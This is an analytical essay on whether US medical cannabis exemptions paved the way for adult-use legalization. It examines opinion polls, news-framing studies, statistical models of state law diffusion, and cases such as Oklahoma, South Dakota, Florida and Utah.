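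*Cannabis Use Among Older Adults* found that only 29 percent of older people who had ever used cannabis reported any medical use, though many of them may have used it decades earlier.

It is therefore partly right both that many patients were recreational users with a card and that much ordinary use is for pain, sleep or anxiety. Often both are true of the same person. Of the Californians who used cannabis both medicinally and recreationally, 64 percent gave pain as a reason. Many of them could have applied truthfully under an exemption that covered pain while also enjoying the drug, so stricter fraud checks would not have excluded them. A state could have excluded them only by requiring proof of severity, which is hard to get for pain, or by leaving pain off the list of qualifying conditions, which would also have turned away people in real distress.

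These records do not show how patients voted, but in Colorado their own votes could not have decided the result. The state had 108,526 registered patients at the end of 2012, and about 2.5 million people voted on Amendment 64 that November. Even if every patient voted yes and would have voted no without a card, the measure would still have passed narrowly without the program. If the exemption decided the result in Colorado, it must have done so mainly by changing the votes of people who were not patients.

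## Opinion surveys and news coverage

Opinion polls cover the wider public as well as patients. Pollsters began asking Americans about marijuana in 1969, long before California's medical exemption. The results show fairly well when opinion changed, but they are less informative about where it changed.

### Support for adult use and medical use

In 1969, 12 percent of Americans told Gallup that marijuana should be legal. Support rose to 28 percent in 1977, then stalled, and was 25 percent in 1995, the year before California's vote. It then rose to 31 percent in 2000, 36 percent in 2005, 50 percent in 2011 and 70 percent in 2023. The full series is in Pew Research Center's *10 facts about Americans and marijuana* (2026).

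The General Social Survey, a mostly government-funded poll that has covered the subject since 1973, followed a similar path. Support was 19 percent in 1973 and 57 percent in 2016, as The Washington Times (2017) reported, and 61 percent in 2018, according to AP-NORC's *Support for Marijuana Legalization Continues to Rise*. In between, Pew Research Center puts support at only 16 percent around 1990. (The 16 percent sometimes attributed to Gallup for the late 1980s probably comes from the General Social Survey too. Gallup's own series has 23 percent in 1985 and then nothing until 1995.)

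Support for legalization started rising soon after the first modern exemption. But few states had exemptions in the late 1990s, and falling crime in those years may also have made people less keen on harsh drug laws.

Support has since slipped, so the medical exemptions have not kept it rising, whatever effect they had earlier. It was 64 percent in Gallup's 2025 poll, and Gallup traces the decline to Republicans, whose support fell 13 points in a year. Morning Consult (2025) found that support among registered voters fell from 64 percent in 2020 to 57 percent. Marijuana use has not fallen with support. *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 17 percent of Americans smoke marijuana, which ties the record.

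Medical use has been far more popular than full legalization throughout. Each pair of figures in the table comes from a single pollster. The polls are from Gallup (1999 and 2010), the think tank Third Way (2014, published in *The Marijuana Middle*), and Pew Research Center (2024).

| Poll | Legal in general, or for recreational use | Legal for medical use | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 1999 | 29% | 73% | 44 |
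| Pew, March 2010 | 41% | 73% | 32 |
| Gallup, October 2010 | 46% | 70% | 24 |
| Third Way, October 2014 | 50% | 78% | 28 |
| Pew, January 2024 | 57% | 88% | 31 |
| Pew, January 2026 | 55% | 88% | 33 |

Most Americans supported medical marijuana before they had seen much of it, so the exemptions can't have created most of that support. *High Support for Medical Marijuana* (Langer, 2010) reports support of 69 percent in 1997, a year after California's vote, and 81 percent in January 2010. By then a majority also favored a loose exemption, with 56 percent saying doctors should be able to prescribe marijuana to anyone they believed it would help.

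Medical exemptions could still have helped people move from accepting medical use to supporting general legalization. Between 2005 and 2010, support for general legalization in Gallup's polls rose by 10 points, while support for medical use fell by 8. This does not fit the simplest common-cause explanation, which assumes that the two rise together. The new supporters of general legalization probably already accepted medical use. We would expect this if the wedge claim were true, but also if tolerance were rising for any other reason, because support for medical use had little room left to grow.

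Some of the gap also depends on which answers a poll offers. Stanford Law School's *What Voters Really Mean When They Say They Support Marijuana Legalization* cites a 2001 book in which Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter noted that responses vary with whether a poll offers decriminalization alongside legalization and prohibition. Pew now lets people choose "medical use only," while Gallup asks only whether marijuana should be legal. That may be why Pew's figure for January 2026 is nine points below Gallup's for 2025, since some people who tell Gallup that marijuana should be legal presumably mean only for medical use.

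### Why attitudes changed

National support can rise because people change their minds or because younger, more tolerant people replace older ones. The General Social Survey interviews different people each time, so researchers can't use it to follow individuals. But they can follow a birth cohort, meaning everyone born in the same period, for example by comparing people born in the 1950s who answered in 1990 with those who answered in 2014. Only immigrants can join a cohort late, so if its support rises a lot, many members must have changed their minds. The rest of the national change comes from generational replacement.

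Generational replacement changes public opinion slowly. Suppose half of adults belong to an older generation with 20 percent support and half to a younger one with 30 percent. If the older generation shrinks to a fifth of adults and nobody changes their mind, national support rises only from 25 to 28 percent.

The sociologist Philip Schwadel examined the General Social Survey from 1973 to 2014 and found that support for legalization had grown in every demographic group. He concluded that too few older people had died for generational replacement to explain such a rapid shift, according to the University of Nebraska-Lincoln's *Changing minds*. Pew found that 63 percent of adults under 30 favored both medical and recreational legalization in 2026, compared with 34 percent of those aged 75 and over. Replacement alone should therefore have raised support after 2023, so the decline since then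 supports his conclusion.

*How and Why Have Attitudes about Cannabis Legalization Changed so Much?* (Felson, Adamczyk and Thomas, 2019) also found that most of the change happened within cohorts, regardless of race, gender, education, religion or party. It combined the General Social Survey with federal data on drug use and word searches of *The New York Times*. Rising use had little effect on attitudes. The share of adults who had used marijuana in the past year grew only from about 10 percent in 2002 to 13.5 percent in 2015, far too little to explain the change in attitudes.

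The study points to three likely causes: fewer Americans belonged to a religion, fewer wanted harsh punishment for criminals, and the news media had begun to frame marijuana differently. The first two have no obvious connection with medical exemptions and favor the common-cause explanation. But the second may be partly an effect, since coming to favor legal marijuana may turn people against harsh sentences.

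Adamczyk, Thomas and Felson later put more weight on the media in *Why Do So Many Americans Now Support Legalizing Marijuana?*, an essay for general readers. They argue that coverage changed shortly before public opinion did, which suggests that it influenced opinion. In the version published by The Conversation, they say the media probably had the greatest influence of the causes they examined. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because they used one newspaper to represent the national media, and many other things also changed in the 1990s, shortly before support rose.

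### States with and without exemptions

The available comparisons do not show that opinion moved further in states with exemptions. Felson and colleagues ruled out geography, among other explanations, and found that when a state legalized cannabis, attitudes in neighboring states did not change in response.

In 2023, Gallup found 70 percent support for legalization both in the states where recreational use was legal and in the other 27. The states that legalized first seem to have been more tolerant of cannabis to begin with, so the rest had probably caught up. But many of those 27 had medical exemptions, so the comparison is a better test of how recreational laws affect opinion than of how medical ones do.

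Pew's 2026 survey separates the two groups. It asked people whether their own state's marijuana laws were too strict.

| Law in the respondent's state | Too strict | About right | Not strict enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and recreational use legal | 7% | 47% | 25% |
| Medical use only | 34% | 25% | 13% |
| Neither, or low-potency products only | 40% | 22% | 10% |

People seem only slightly more content under an exemption than under a ban. This fits poorly with the safety-valve explanation, under which an exemption should have removed much of the discontent. There is also no sign that exemptions make people impatient for further legalization. But residents of states with strict bans may like strict laws, which would hide some of an exemption's effect.

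Kansas has no medical exemption, not even for low-potency products. Angell (2026), in *Kansans Support Legalizing Marijuana For Recreational And Medical Use, Poll Shows*, reports on a Fort Hays State University survey in which majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents favored recreational legalization. Kansans did not need an exemption of their own to reach that view. They may have learned from those of neighboring states, since Colorado and Missouri have legalized adult use and Nebraska and Oklahoma allow medical use.

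People can also support medical use without supporting recreational use, at least for a while. In Australia, support for medical cannabis stayed at about 69 percent from 2004 to 2013, then rose in a 2016 survey, the year patients gained legal access. *Personal Correlates of Support for Medical and Recreational Cannabis Legalization in Australia* reports that support for recreational use did not rise with it, and most Australians remained opposed. A survey from the year access began can't rule out a later effect on support for recreational use.

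These comparisons make it unlikely that local experience of medical exemptions was the main cause of the national rise in support. Support for adult use grew at roughly the national rate in California and Colorado, which is consistent with this conclusion. News about medical marijuana could still have changed minds across the country at the same time.

### Vann's study of news coverage

If medical marijuana changed opinion through the news, stories about patients should have become common before coverage turned favorable. For *The Evolution of Marijuana Politics in the United States*, the sociologist Vann (2019) collected 6,680 newspaper articles from 1990 to 2016 that mentioned marijuana. Of these, 787 named at least one of four groups that campaign for reform, such as NORML.

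A computer program scored each article's tone using a list of words marked as positive (such as "progress"), negative (such as "unfairness") or neutral. It rated 3,181 articles as negative, 3,142 as neutral and 357 as positive.

Vann then searched for words associated with six frames (ways of presenting the subject). An article could have several frames. The last column of the table shows odds, converted from Vann's regression results for the 5,893 articles that named no campaign group. It compares articles that have a frame with otherwise similar articles without it.

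| Frame | Words that counted | Articles | Odds of a negative tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Tax, revenue, dollar, money | 2,316 | 16% higher |
| Politics | Words beginning "vot" or "politic" | 1,516 | 34% lower |
| Rights | Rights | 1,255 | No clear difference |
| Patients | Patient, words beginning "medic" | 806 | 32% lower |
| Policing | Policing, or police with a mention of Black or Latino people | 126 | 92% higher |
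| Liberties | Freedom, words beginning "libert" | 84 | 50% lower |

Coverage increased sharply after California's 1996 vote and peaked in 2010 and 2014, when adult-use measures were on state ballots. Negative articles did not stay below half of the total until after 2010, and neutral ones were the majority from 2013. Revenue was the most common frame for nearly the whole period, and both the revenue and politics frames grew. Patient stories were less common and spiked in 2010 and 2014, as did coverage overall.

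Medical framing seems to have grown alongside more favorable coverage rather than before it, but Vann's regression compares articles with one another and can't establish which change came first. Articles about patients were less likely to be negative, but they made up only 12 percent of the total. Among articles with the same frames, the odds of negative coverage also fell by about 2 percent a year, or roughly 45 percent over the whole period, so a growing number of patient stories can explain only part of the change.

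Vann attributes the milder tone to a shift in framing, especially toward revenue. But revenue stories were somewhat more likely to score as negative, which Vann had not expected. Vann suggests this is because many of them criticized prohibition while praising legalization. If so, the program was measuring how positive or negative an article's words were rather than how favorably it portrayed marijuana. A sympathetic story about a cancer patient's pain could score as negative for the same reason.

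The searches were crude in other ways. For example, they counted an article about a proposed stadium in Colorado Springs as a revenue story, though it mentioned marijuana only for comparison. The newspapers were also not typical. The largest contributors were the *Philadelphia Tribune*, a Black newspaper, and the weekly *Colorado Springs Independent*, and Vann left national dailies out of the larger group of articles. This coverage may differ a good deal from what most Americans read or saw on television.

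In a 2024 Pew survey, 52 percent of Americans said recreational legalization was good for local economies and only 17 percent said it was bad, while more people said it made communities less safe than said it made them safer. Medical programs may have contributed to the economic argument for legalization. The stadium article compared the project's expected tax revenue with the $1.1 million the city had collected from medical marijuana the year before. Kilmer and MacCoun similarly argued that medical sales showed states they could tax the drug. On this account, dispensaries helped legalization by producing tax receipts, whether or not anyone sympathized with patients.

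### An experiment on the word "medical"

*Has the “M” word been framed?* reports an experiment that compared support for legalizing "marijuana," "cannabis," "medical marijuana" and "medical cannabis" among people who each saw one of the four terms. Support was 50.1 percent for marijuana and 50.3 percent for cannabis, so the choice between those two words made no difference. Adding "medical" raised support by 12 points for marijuana, to 62.2 percent, and by 9 points for cannabis, to 59.7 percent.

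The effect is modest and doesn't show that medical arguments persuade people to support adult use. Respondents who saw "medical marijuana" were judging a more limited policy, and some supported it because it was more limited. In a better experiment, people would read about a patient, tax revenue or something unrelated, and then all would answer whether any adult should be able to buy the drug. They would answer again some weeks later, because a touching story may have only a brief effect.

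### Separating local experience from national news

Even that experiment would show only that medical stories can change minds, not that they did so after 1996. Television markets that cross state lines offer one way to test whether they did. Some counties in states without an exemption get their local news from a city in a state that has one. If opinion in those counties followed that of other viewers of the same stations, news coverage would be the more likely cause. If it changed abruptly at the state border, the more likely cause would be the law or the dispensaries.

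Repeated interviews with the same people would also help, especially if they began before an exemption passed and recorded how far each person lived from a dispensary. Researchers could then check whether people saw marijuana as a medicine before they supported adult use, and whether those living near a dispensary changed their views first. Such a study would be starting late, because 79 percent of Americans already lived in a county with a dispensary by 2024. State polls from 1996 to 2012, matched with local news archives, are probably the best remaining source.

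## Statistical comparisons of the states

Old state polls are patchy, but the dates of the laws are well known, and at first sight they strongly support the wedge claim. All 24 states that have legalized adult use exempted medical use first, and the share of exempting states that went on to legalize has grown. It was none of 13 in January 2009 and eight of 28 in January 2017, according to Third Way's *America's Marijuana Evolution*. The government relations firm MultiState counted 21 of 37 in March 2023, and by the end of 2026 it was 24 of 41.

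### The order and timing of the laws

The wait between the two laws ranges from about one year in Virginia to 20 in California. The median is 11 years, close to Colorado's 12. The table groups states by when they exempted medical use, using the date of the vote or signature rather than the date of the first sale.

| Medical exemption passed | States | Legalized adult use by the end of 2026 | Average wait among those that did |
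|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2000 | 8 | 7 | 15.9 years |
| 2004 to 2012 | 10 | 10 | 11.5 years |
| 2013 to 2026 | 23 | 7 | 6.0 years |

Some of the dates depend on what counts as a medical exemption. The Marijuana Policy Project's *Types of marijuana policy reform laws* counts one only if, among other things, patients can use cannabis without breaking state law and have a realistic way to get it within the state. Arizona's exemption dates from 2010 by that test, although its voters approved medical measures in 1996 and 1998.

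The average wait between medical exemption and full legalization has fallen, but this doesn't mean that exemptions now lead to legalization sooner. The average leaves out states that haven't legalized adult use. Every adult-use law so far passed between 2012 and 2023, so a state that exempted medical use in 2014 is counted only if it legalized within nine years.

The number of states that legalized is more informative. Of the 18 states with medical exemptions by the end of 2012, all but Hawaii have legalized, compared with seven of the 23 that adopted exemptions later. An exemption may take a decade or so to weaken a ban. But the states that adopted exemptions early were unusually tolerant of cannabis, which could also explain the difference.

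In 2015, before Ohio had a medical law, its voters rejected a measure to legalize medical and adult use together, with only 36 percent in favor. The legislature exempted medical use in 2016, and in 2023 voters approved adult use with 57 percent. National support for legalization in Gallup's polls rose by only about 10 points between 2016 and 2023, so the national trend alone doesn't explain Ohio's 21-point gain. However, the 2015 measure would have reserved commercial growing for ten sites controlled by its own investors, which many supporters of legalization disliked. That probably explains a large part of the difference.

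### How a common cause could produce the same order

The common-cause explanation predicts the same order. In the earlier example, a state reaches majority support for medical use about 17 years before it does for adult use, because support for medical use stays 25 points higher while both rise 1.5 points a year.

A second, less tolerant state, where support for both laws is 15 points lower, would pass each law ten years later than the first. A researcher who had the dates but no polls would find that the longer a state has had an exemption, the more likely it is to have legalized. Exemptions would then appear to gradually weaken bans, even though the exemption had no effect on legalization in either state.

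The example is too simple. It predicts a 17-year wait in every state, but the real waits vary widely. It also assumes that states act as soon as a majority agrees, but 73 percent of Americans supported medical marijuana in 1999, when only a few states had exempted it.

Both problems disappear if legislators are slow. If they take ten years to act on majority support for medical use but act at once on majority support for adult use, the wait shrinks from 17 years to seven. With enough such adjustments, the common-cause explanation can fit almost any set of dates, so the dates alone aren't enough to test it.

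### Event history analysis

Political scientists usually study the spread of state laws with event history analysis, which medical researchers use to study survival. Each state contributes one observation, called a state-year, for every year until it passes the law, and then drops out of the data. If 40 states still ban adult use at the start of a year and two legalize it, the chance of legalizing that year is 5 percent. If ten of the 40 are liberal and both states that legalized are among them, the chance is 20 percent for liberal states and zero for the rest.

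A statistical model compares the states on many characteristics at once and over many years. It estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the yearly rate of adoption when the others stay the same.

The method cannot meaningfully estimate how much an exemption multiplies the rate of legalization, because the rate for states without one is zero and any positive rate is infinitely larger. Researchers have to use other measures, such as how long a state has had its exemption, how loose it is, or how often medical marijuana has been on the ballot.

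### Vann's model of adult-use laws

Vann, whose newspaper data the previous section described, chose the last of these. The model covers every state except Alaska from 1990 to 2016, or 1,313 state-years. It includes the Democratic share of the presidential vote, the closeness of elections, public support for legalization, news coverage, and the share of neighboring states that had already legalized. To measure policy feedback, Vann counted the medical marijuana measures that had previously appeared on each state's ballot.

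In the simplest version, each earlier medical measure multiplies the rate of legalization by about ten, and in the version Vann considers the best fit, by about 14. Vann concludes that reformers of contentious policies may need a "foot-in-the-door" approach, in which a narrower law creates a group of beneficiaries and so prepares the way for a broader one.

This is the most direct statistical support for the wedge claim, but it is weaker than it looks. When Vann adds controls for population, education and race, the same coefficient implies that one medical measure multiplies the rate by more than 2,000. Estimates swing like this when a model is fitted to too few events. The sample has 1,313 state-years but only seven legalizations, and the fullest model uses 12 characteristics to explain them. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events, in this case legalizations, per characteristic.

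The feedback variable is also an odd measure of exemptions, because it counts ballot measures that failed but not exemptions that legislatures passed. All seven legalizations came through ballot initiatives, which let citizens propose a law and put it to a statewide vote. Only about half the states allow initiatives. The others scored zero for feedback, and none of them legalized during the period. Vann's models don't control for this difference, so the variable may largely reflect which states allow initiatives.

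The models also control poorly for tolerance of marijuana. Vann estimated each state's support for legalization from national polls, which interview few people in small states, and assumed that support changed at a steady rate between polls. The resulting estimates range from 0 to 100 percent. No state has ever been unanimous about marijuana, so some of them must rest on a handful of interviews. When tolerance is measured badly, a model attributes part of its effect to whatever tends to accompany it, such as earlier votes on medical marijuana.

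The result for news coverage is also hard to interpret. In a given state and year, each additional article that mentioned money or taxes was associated with a 12 percent higher rate of legalization. Vann takes this as evidence that talk of revenue helped win over voters, but newspapers presumably write more about marijuana taxes when a legalization measure is already on the ballot.

Other models give different results from Vann's on the effect of neighboring states. Vann found no clear effect in three versions and a negative effect in the fourth. *Marijuana Policy Diffusion In The United States* (Valentine, 2020) used a similar method on all 50 states and found that both medical and adult-use laws spread regionally. With so few legalizations to study, a different choice of years or controls can easily change the result.

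According to Vann's list of ballot measures, Alaska and Nevada each voted on legalizing adult use three times while they had a medical exemption. In both states, support rose less than it did in Gallup's national polls. Support in Alaska rose 12 points, from 41 percent in 2000 to 53 percent in 2014, while national support rose 19 points between 2000 and 2011 alone. Support in Nevada rose 15 points, from 39 percent in 2002 to 54 percent in 2016, while national support rose 24 points between 2005 and 2016.

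Votes and polls are not strictly comparable, because opponents campaign against a ballot measure and some people who tell a pollster yes will vote no. But the later measures were more restrictive, which should have made the gains larger. Alaska's 2000 measure applied from age 18 and set no limit on possession, while the 2014 one applied from 21 and allowed an ounce. Neither state shows any sign that living with an exemption made voters come to support adult use faster than other Americans did.

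### Ballot initiatives and the states that use them

The causes of medical exemptions matter too, because they may also lead states to legalize fully. *Uncooperative federal government has led to innovation on marijuana policy* (Hannah and Mallinson, 2017) describes an event history model of medical cannabis laws from 1996 to 2014. States that allow ballot initiatives were three times as likely to adopt a medical law. An increase of one standard deviation in a state's liberalism, roughly the gap between an average state and a clearly liberal one, raised the odds of adoption by 145 percent.

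States with many evangelical Christians were much less likely to adopt medical cannabis laws. (Hannah and Mallinson report a 130 percent decrease in the odds, but odds can't fall by more than 100 percent. They may mean that the odds are 2.3 times as high where evangelical membership is one standard deviation lower.) States also tended to follow others with a similar ideology.

Budget problems and pressure from potential patients or other users made no difference to whether a state exempted medical use. Hannah and Mallinson's journal article *Defiant Innovation* (2018) concludes that political and institutional strength matters much more than medical or fiscal need. The exempting states were mostly liberal, less religious states where citizens could write laws themselves. If need had decided which states exempted medical use, they might have been a fairly ordinary mix, and their later history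 would be good evidence of what exemptions do. Decriminalization, medical exemptions and adult-use legalization have all spread along much the same cultural and political lines.

The ballot initiative alone could almost explain the early part of that pattern. *How the US states have learned from each other* (Hannah and Mallinson 2020) points out that seven of the first eight medical programs passed by initiative. The same seven states were among the first eight to legalize adult use, and all eight did so by initiative. The other early medical state, Hawaii, does not let citizens propose laws. Its place among the first eight to legalize adult use went to Massachusetts, which had passed its medical law by initiative in 2012.

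Initiatives matter most where legislators refuse to act, because voters have less need of them when legislators are willing to pass the law. For this reason, Rugeley, Frendreis and Tatalovich (2021), in *Direct democracy, policy diffusion, and medicalized marijuana*, argue that a model should combine whether a state has the initiative with whatever political obstacle is blocking the legislature, rather than include the initiative alone. They also argue that early adoptions had to come through direct democracy before the idea could spread from state to state.

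Several states without the citizen initiative have legalized adult use, though in 2018 The Monkey Cage's *Has the U.S. reached a tipping point in marijuana legalization* suggested that such states might find it harder to liberalize. Of the 24 adult-use states, 13 legalized by citizen initiative, two (Maryland and New Jersey) through a measure that legislators put to the voters, and nine through the legislature alone. All nine had exempted medical use first, so the initiative alone can't explain why medical laws came before adult-use laws, though legislators have the same reason as campaigners to start with the more popular law.

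### How medical laws changed after they passed

Event history analysis usually treats a medical law as a single event, so it misses what happens to the law afterward. In *Understanding Patterns in Medical Marijuana Laws* (2013), a RAND working paper, Hunt, Miles and Boustead instead coded the rules of all 50 states and Washington, D.C., for each year from 1990 to 2012, using 31 yes-or-no items such as whether patients could grow marijuana at home. They then used a statistical procedure to sort the results into types of law whose provisions tended to occur together.

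The table shows the five types. The last column gives the yearly chance of moving to the Mixed Supply type, compared with the chance for a place that allowed nothing.

| Type of law | What it typically allowed | Share in 1990 | Share in 2012 | Chance of moving to Mixed Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Nothing | 65% | 39% | Baseline |
| Research Purposes | Marijuana for medical studies | 24% | 18% | No clear difference |
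| Pharmaceutical Framework | Prescriptions, with no lawful supply | 12% | 10% | No clear difference |
| Home Remedy | Home growing for listed conditions | 0% | 4% | 13 points higher |
| Mixed Supply | Home growing, dispensaries or state supply, in varying combinations | 0% | 29% | Already there |

Laws that gave patients no marijuana do not seem to have led to full legalization. This fits the history of the late 1970s and 1980s, when states passed symbolic medical laws and support for legalization did not follow. Laws that let patients grow their own marijuana were different. Voters passed all of them by initiative, and legislatures often added other kinds of supply later, much as in Colorado.

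The 13-point difference is barely statistically significant, and the Home Remedy type made up about 3 percent of the observations. We would also expect such a difference if voters who pass one medical law are simply more willing to accept another. Hunt and colleagues suggest that states may have been learning which legal arrangements worked. Their data end too early to capture the first adult-use laws, so they are evidence about whether exemptions widen, but not about whether exemptions lead to legalization.

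In *Influences on cannabis policy design and adaptation in the American states*, Neeley and Richardson (2025) followed the laws through 2020 and included adult use. They recorded 36 provisions in three groups of 12. Pharmaceutical provisions treat cannabis as a controlled medicine, with rules such as compulsory patient registers and product testing. Permissive provisions give users more freedom, for instance to grow cannabis at home. Fiscal provisions treat cannabis as a source of revenue. They scored each state from 0 to 100 on each group every year, so one provision is worth about eight points.

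Their method, called fixed effects, improves on a straight comparison of states by removing every difference between states that stays constant, along with changes that affect all states in the same year. It then tests whether a state's laws changed more than usual when its politics or its neighbors' laws changed. If Oregon is more tolerant than Alabama, for example, that difference can distort the result only if it is growing.

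Scores in all three groups rose with the Democratic share of the legislature and with the average score of neighboring states, weighted by ideological similarity. A ten-point rise in that average was associated with a rise of about four points in a state's own score. States with more people on disability benefits also tended to have higher scores. This differs from Hannah and Mallinson's finding that medical need made no difference, perhaps because need affects the details of a law more than whether it passes.

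Legalizing by ballot measure was associated with increases of 23 points or more in the pharmaceutical and permissive scores, and about 13 points in the fiscal score. Neeley and Richardson expected voters' initiatives to affect what legislators added later. However, part of the increase in the permissive and fiscal scores is automatic, because they count adult-use provisions such as approval of recreational cannabis and taxes on its sale.

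The same overlap prevents the study from testing the wedge claim, because a state's permissive score goes up when it lets patients grow cannabis and again when it lets everyone possess it. *Influence of Socio-Ecological and Economic Correlates on Marijuana Legalization Policy* has a similar limitation. It puts each state on a three-step scale, with no medical or adult-use law at the bottom, a medical law in the middle and both laws at the top. The scale describes the states accurately enough, but it assumes that medical laws come first, so it can't be used to explain why they do. If Neeley and Richardson's medical and adult-use provisions were scored separately, researchers could test whether states with looser medical rules in one year were more likely to approve adult use in the next few.

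Comparing states is a poor way to detect the effect of federal tolerance, because every state received each Justice Department memo at the same time. Hannah and Mallinson found in 2017 that states were no more likely to exempt medical use under President Obama, despite milder signals from his Justice Department. In 2020 they argued that the department's memos had changed the content of medical cannabis laws by encouraging states to regulate more closely. Neeley and Richardson found almost no separate effect of the memos once they accounted for ballot measures.

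### The missing comparison

An ideal study would choose at random which states could exempt medical use and then follow them for 20 years. Comparing states with and without the ballot initiative is a flawed substitute, because the initiative made early medical exemptions more likely but also made adult-use legalization easier. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of an exemption with the initiative's own effect on legalization, even though most states that have the initiative adopted it about a century ago for reasons unrelated to cannabis.

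More data of the same kind won't help much, because there are only 50 states and they copy one another. Hannah and Mallinson report that states send delegations to inspect other states' programs, and that early adopters such as Colorado share their expertise. They believe experience with medical cannabis helped advocates win legal adult use in the 11 states that had it by 2020. Comparing states misses any such help that one state's experience gave advocates in another. *Policy and Political Learning* (2020) adds that studies of how policies spread often infer that states learned from one another, which statistics can't definitively show.

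Comparisons between states can just as easily miss effects that pass through Congress. Trachtman (2022), in *State Policy and National Representation*, argues that a reform in one state can increase the pressure on its members of Congress to support a matching federal policy. Any resulting change in federal law would affect states both with and without exemptions.

Close votes are a more promising source of evidence. If one state narrowly approves a medical measure and another narrowly rejects one, chance may account for much of the difference in outcome. Arizona approved its exemption in 2010 by about 4,300 votes out of nearly 1.7 million, and legalized adult use ten years later. Arkansas rejected a medical measure in 2012, with 49 percent in favor, and had not legalized adult use by the end of 2026. The pair fits the wedge claim, but Arkansas is more conservative than Arizona, and it passed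 a medical exemption in 2016. A convincing study would need dozens of such pairs, and the states have not held enough close votes.

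## Exemptions that stayed medical, and attempts at reversal

Seventeen states exempt medical use and still ban cannabis for everyone else. The claim that medical exemptions lead to full legalization would be weaker if the states where patients get cannabis most easily were less willing to legalize than similar states with strict rules. Oklahoma may fit this pattern.

### Oklahoma's loose exemption

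In June 2018 Oklahoma voters approved State Question 788 with about 57 percent in favor. The political scientists Mallinson and Hannah wrote in The Monkey Cage that this was unusual because the law was more permissive than most, the state's Republican leaders opposed it, and it passed in a conservative state during a primary, when mainly committed party members vote.

The law has no list of qualifying conditions. A doctor signs a form, and the state issues a two-year card that lets the holder carry three ounces, keep eight at home and grow six mature plants. Businesses paid a flat $2,500 for a license, and the law set no limit on how many could open. By early 2023 about 370,000 people had a card, roughly one adult in eight, while Colorado's register had peaked at about one resident in 40.

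In March 2023 Oklahomans rejected State Question 820, which would have let anyone aged 21 or over buy cannabis. It lost in all 77 counties and got 38 percent of the vote. If living with medical cannabis leads voters to accept adult use, it should have done so in Oklahoma. Mallinson and Hannah had expected the remaining states to adopt medical use "and probably, from there, recreational use as well."

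Easy medical access may have removed the demand for full legalization. About 217,000 people voted yes, far fewer than the number of cardholders, so at least 150,000 cardholders stayed home or voted no. They had little to gain, because they could already buy from more than 2,000 shops. However, only about a quarter of registered voters took part, so most people stayed home whether or not they held a card.

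The vote totals from 2018 and 2023 are weak evidence for the safety-valve explanation. The yes vote fell from 507,582 to 217,078, while the no vote fell only from 385,176 to 349,284. Reformers could have lost interest after winning in 2018, but the first vote was on medical use and the second on adult use, so anyone who favored medical use only would have voted yes and then no. In Pew's national polls, medical use is about 30 points more popular than adult use. In Oklahoma the gap between the two votes was 19 points. A conservative state where medical use won 57 percent of the vote would probably have rejected adult use whatever its medical law allowed.

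Arkansas, North Dakota and South Dakota are a better comparison for Oklahoma. Donald Trump won between 62 and 65 percent of the vote in all four states in 2020, but these three have stricter medical exemptions, with lists of qualifying conditions. The table covers the medical-only states that voted on adult use between 2018 and 2024.

| State | Medical exemption approved | Share in favor of adult use | Result |
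|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | 2016 | 44% in 2022 | Failed |
| Florida | 2016 | 56% in 2024 | Failed, because it needed 60% |
| North Dakota | 2016 | 41% in 2018, 45% in 2022, 47% in 2024 | Failed each time |
| Oklahoma | 2018 | 38% in 2023 | Failed |
| South Dakota | 2020 | 54% in 2020, 47% in 2022, 44% in 2024 | Passed in 2020 but struck down in court, then failed twice |

In 2022, adult-use measures got between 44 and 47 percent of the vote in the three states with stricter exemptions. Oklahoma's result a few months later was six to nine points lower, as the safety-valve explanation predicts. The timing of the election may explain some of the gap. The campaign had wanted to be on the November 2022 ballot, but the state took too long to check its signatures, and the governor then called a special election for March.

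Oklahoma's medical market had also become disorderly. The state had licensed more than 9,000 growers at the peak, far more than its patients needed, and police said much of the crop went to illegal buyers in other states. In August 2022 the state stopped issuing new business licenses. That November a gunman killed four people at a marijuana farm northwest of Oklahoma City. Opponents of State Question 820 could argue that the state should get control of the medical trade before allowing a larger one.

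So the loose exemption probably hurt the campaign for adult use, either by satisfying people who wanted cannabis or by alarming people who didn't. We can't separate these effects using the votes. Oklahoma's vote came only five years after the exemption passed, while the median wait among states that legalized was 11 years. Colorado voters rejected adult use six years after their exemption passed and approved it six years after that. Oklahoma's vote is therefore good evidence that a very loose exemption doesn't necessarily lead to legalization quickly, but weak evidence about whether it eventually will.

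South Dakota fits the wedge claim nearly as badly. In 2020 its voters approved medical and adult use on the same day, before any patient there had a card. A court struck down the adult-use measure because it dealt with more than one subject. Medical shops opened in 2022, and support for adult use then fell in two successive votes. Turnout can't explain the whole decline, because the 2020 and 2024 votes were both in presidential years. But the later measures, unlike the first, would have legalized possession and home growing without shops, so they offered no tax revenue. In North Dakota, support rose over much the same years.

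### Florida's 60 percent rule

Florida requires 60 percent of the vote to amend its constitution, and its citizens can't propose ordinary statutes. The 60 percent threshold delayed medical cannabis, which failed with 58 percent in 2014 and passed with 71 percent in 2016. Adult-use legalization failed in 2024 with 56 percent, although Colorado had legalized with 55 percent and California with 57.

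Florida is therefore poor evidence against the wedge claim, because most of its voters wanted to legalize recreational use eight years after they had exempted medical use. It is also the clearest example of policy feedback so far. Trulieve, the state's largest medical cannabis company, gave the 2024 legalization campaign more than $140 million, nearly all of the campaign's money.

Rauch and Wallach had listed medical businesses among the groups that long opposed legalization. Trulieve had different incentives because the amendment would have let existing medical companies sell to all adults. Florida licenses few companies and requires each to grow, process and sell its own products, so newcomers would have struggled to catch up. A protected medical industry may therefore support legalization if it expects to keep its protection.

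The money didn't decide the result, and it let opponents describe the amendment as one company's attempt to write its business plan into the constitution. Governor Ron DeSantis campaigned against it, and state agencies ran advertisements about the dangers of marijuana. A second attempt didn't get enough valid signatures for the 2026 ballot.

### Utah, Texas and Montana

Utah's legislature took control of the exemption almost at once. In November 2018, 53 percent of voters approved Proposition 2. In December, legislators replaced it with a law they had negotiated before the vote with the measure's main sponsors and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which opposed the proposition and has great influence in the state. The new law removed the right of patients who lived far from an outlet to grow their own cannabis, allowed fewer outlets and required each to employ pharmacists.

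Utah's legislature could rewrite the medical cannabis initiative by an ordinary vote, which California's could not have done because the state constitution protects voter initiatives. The legislature's changes narrowed supply more than eligibility, and chronic pain still qualifies. Utah has no large independent retail trade to campaign for adult use, but its conservative politics would make legalization unlikely even with one.

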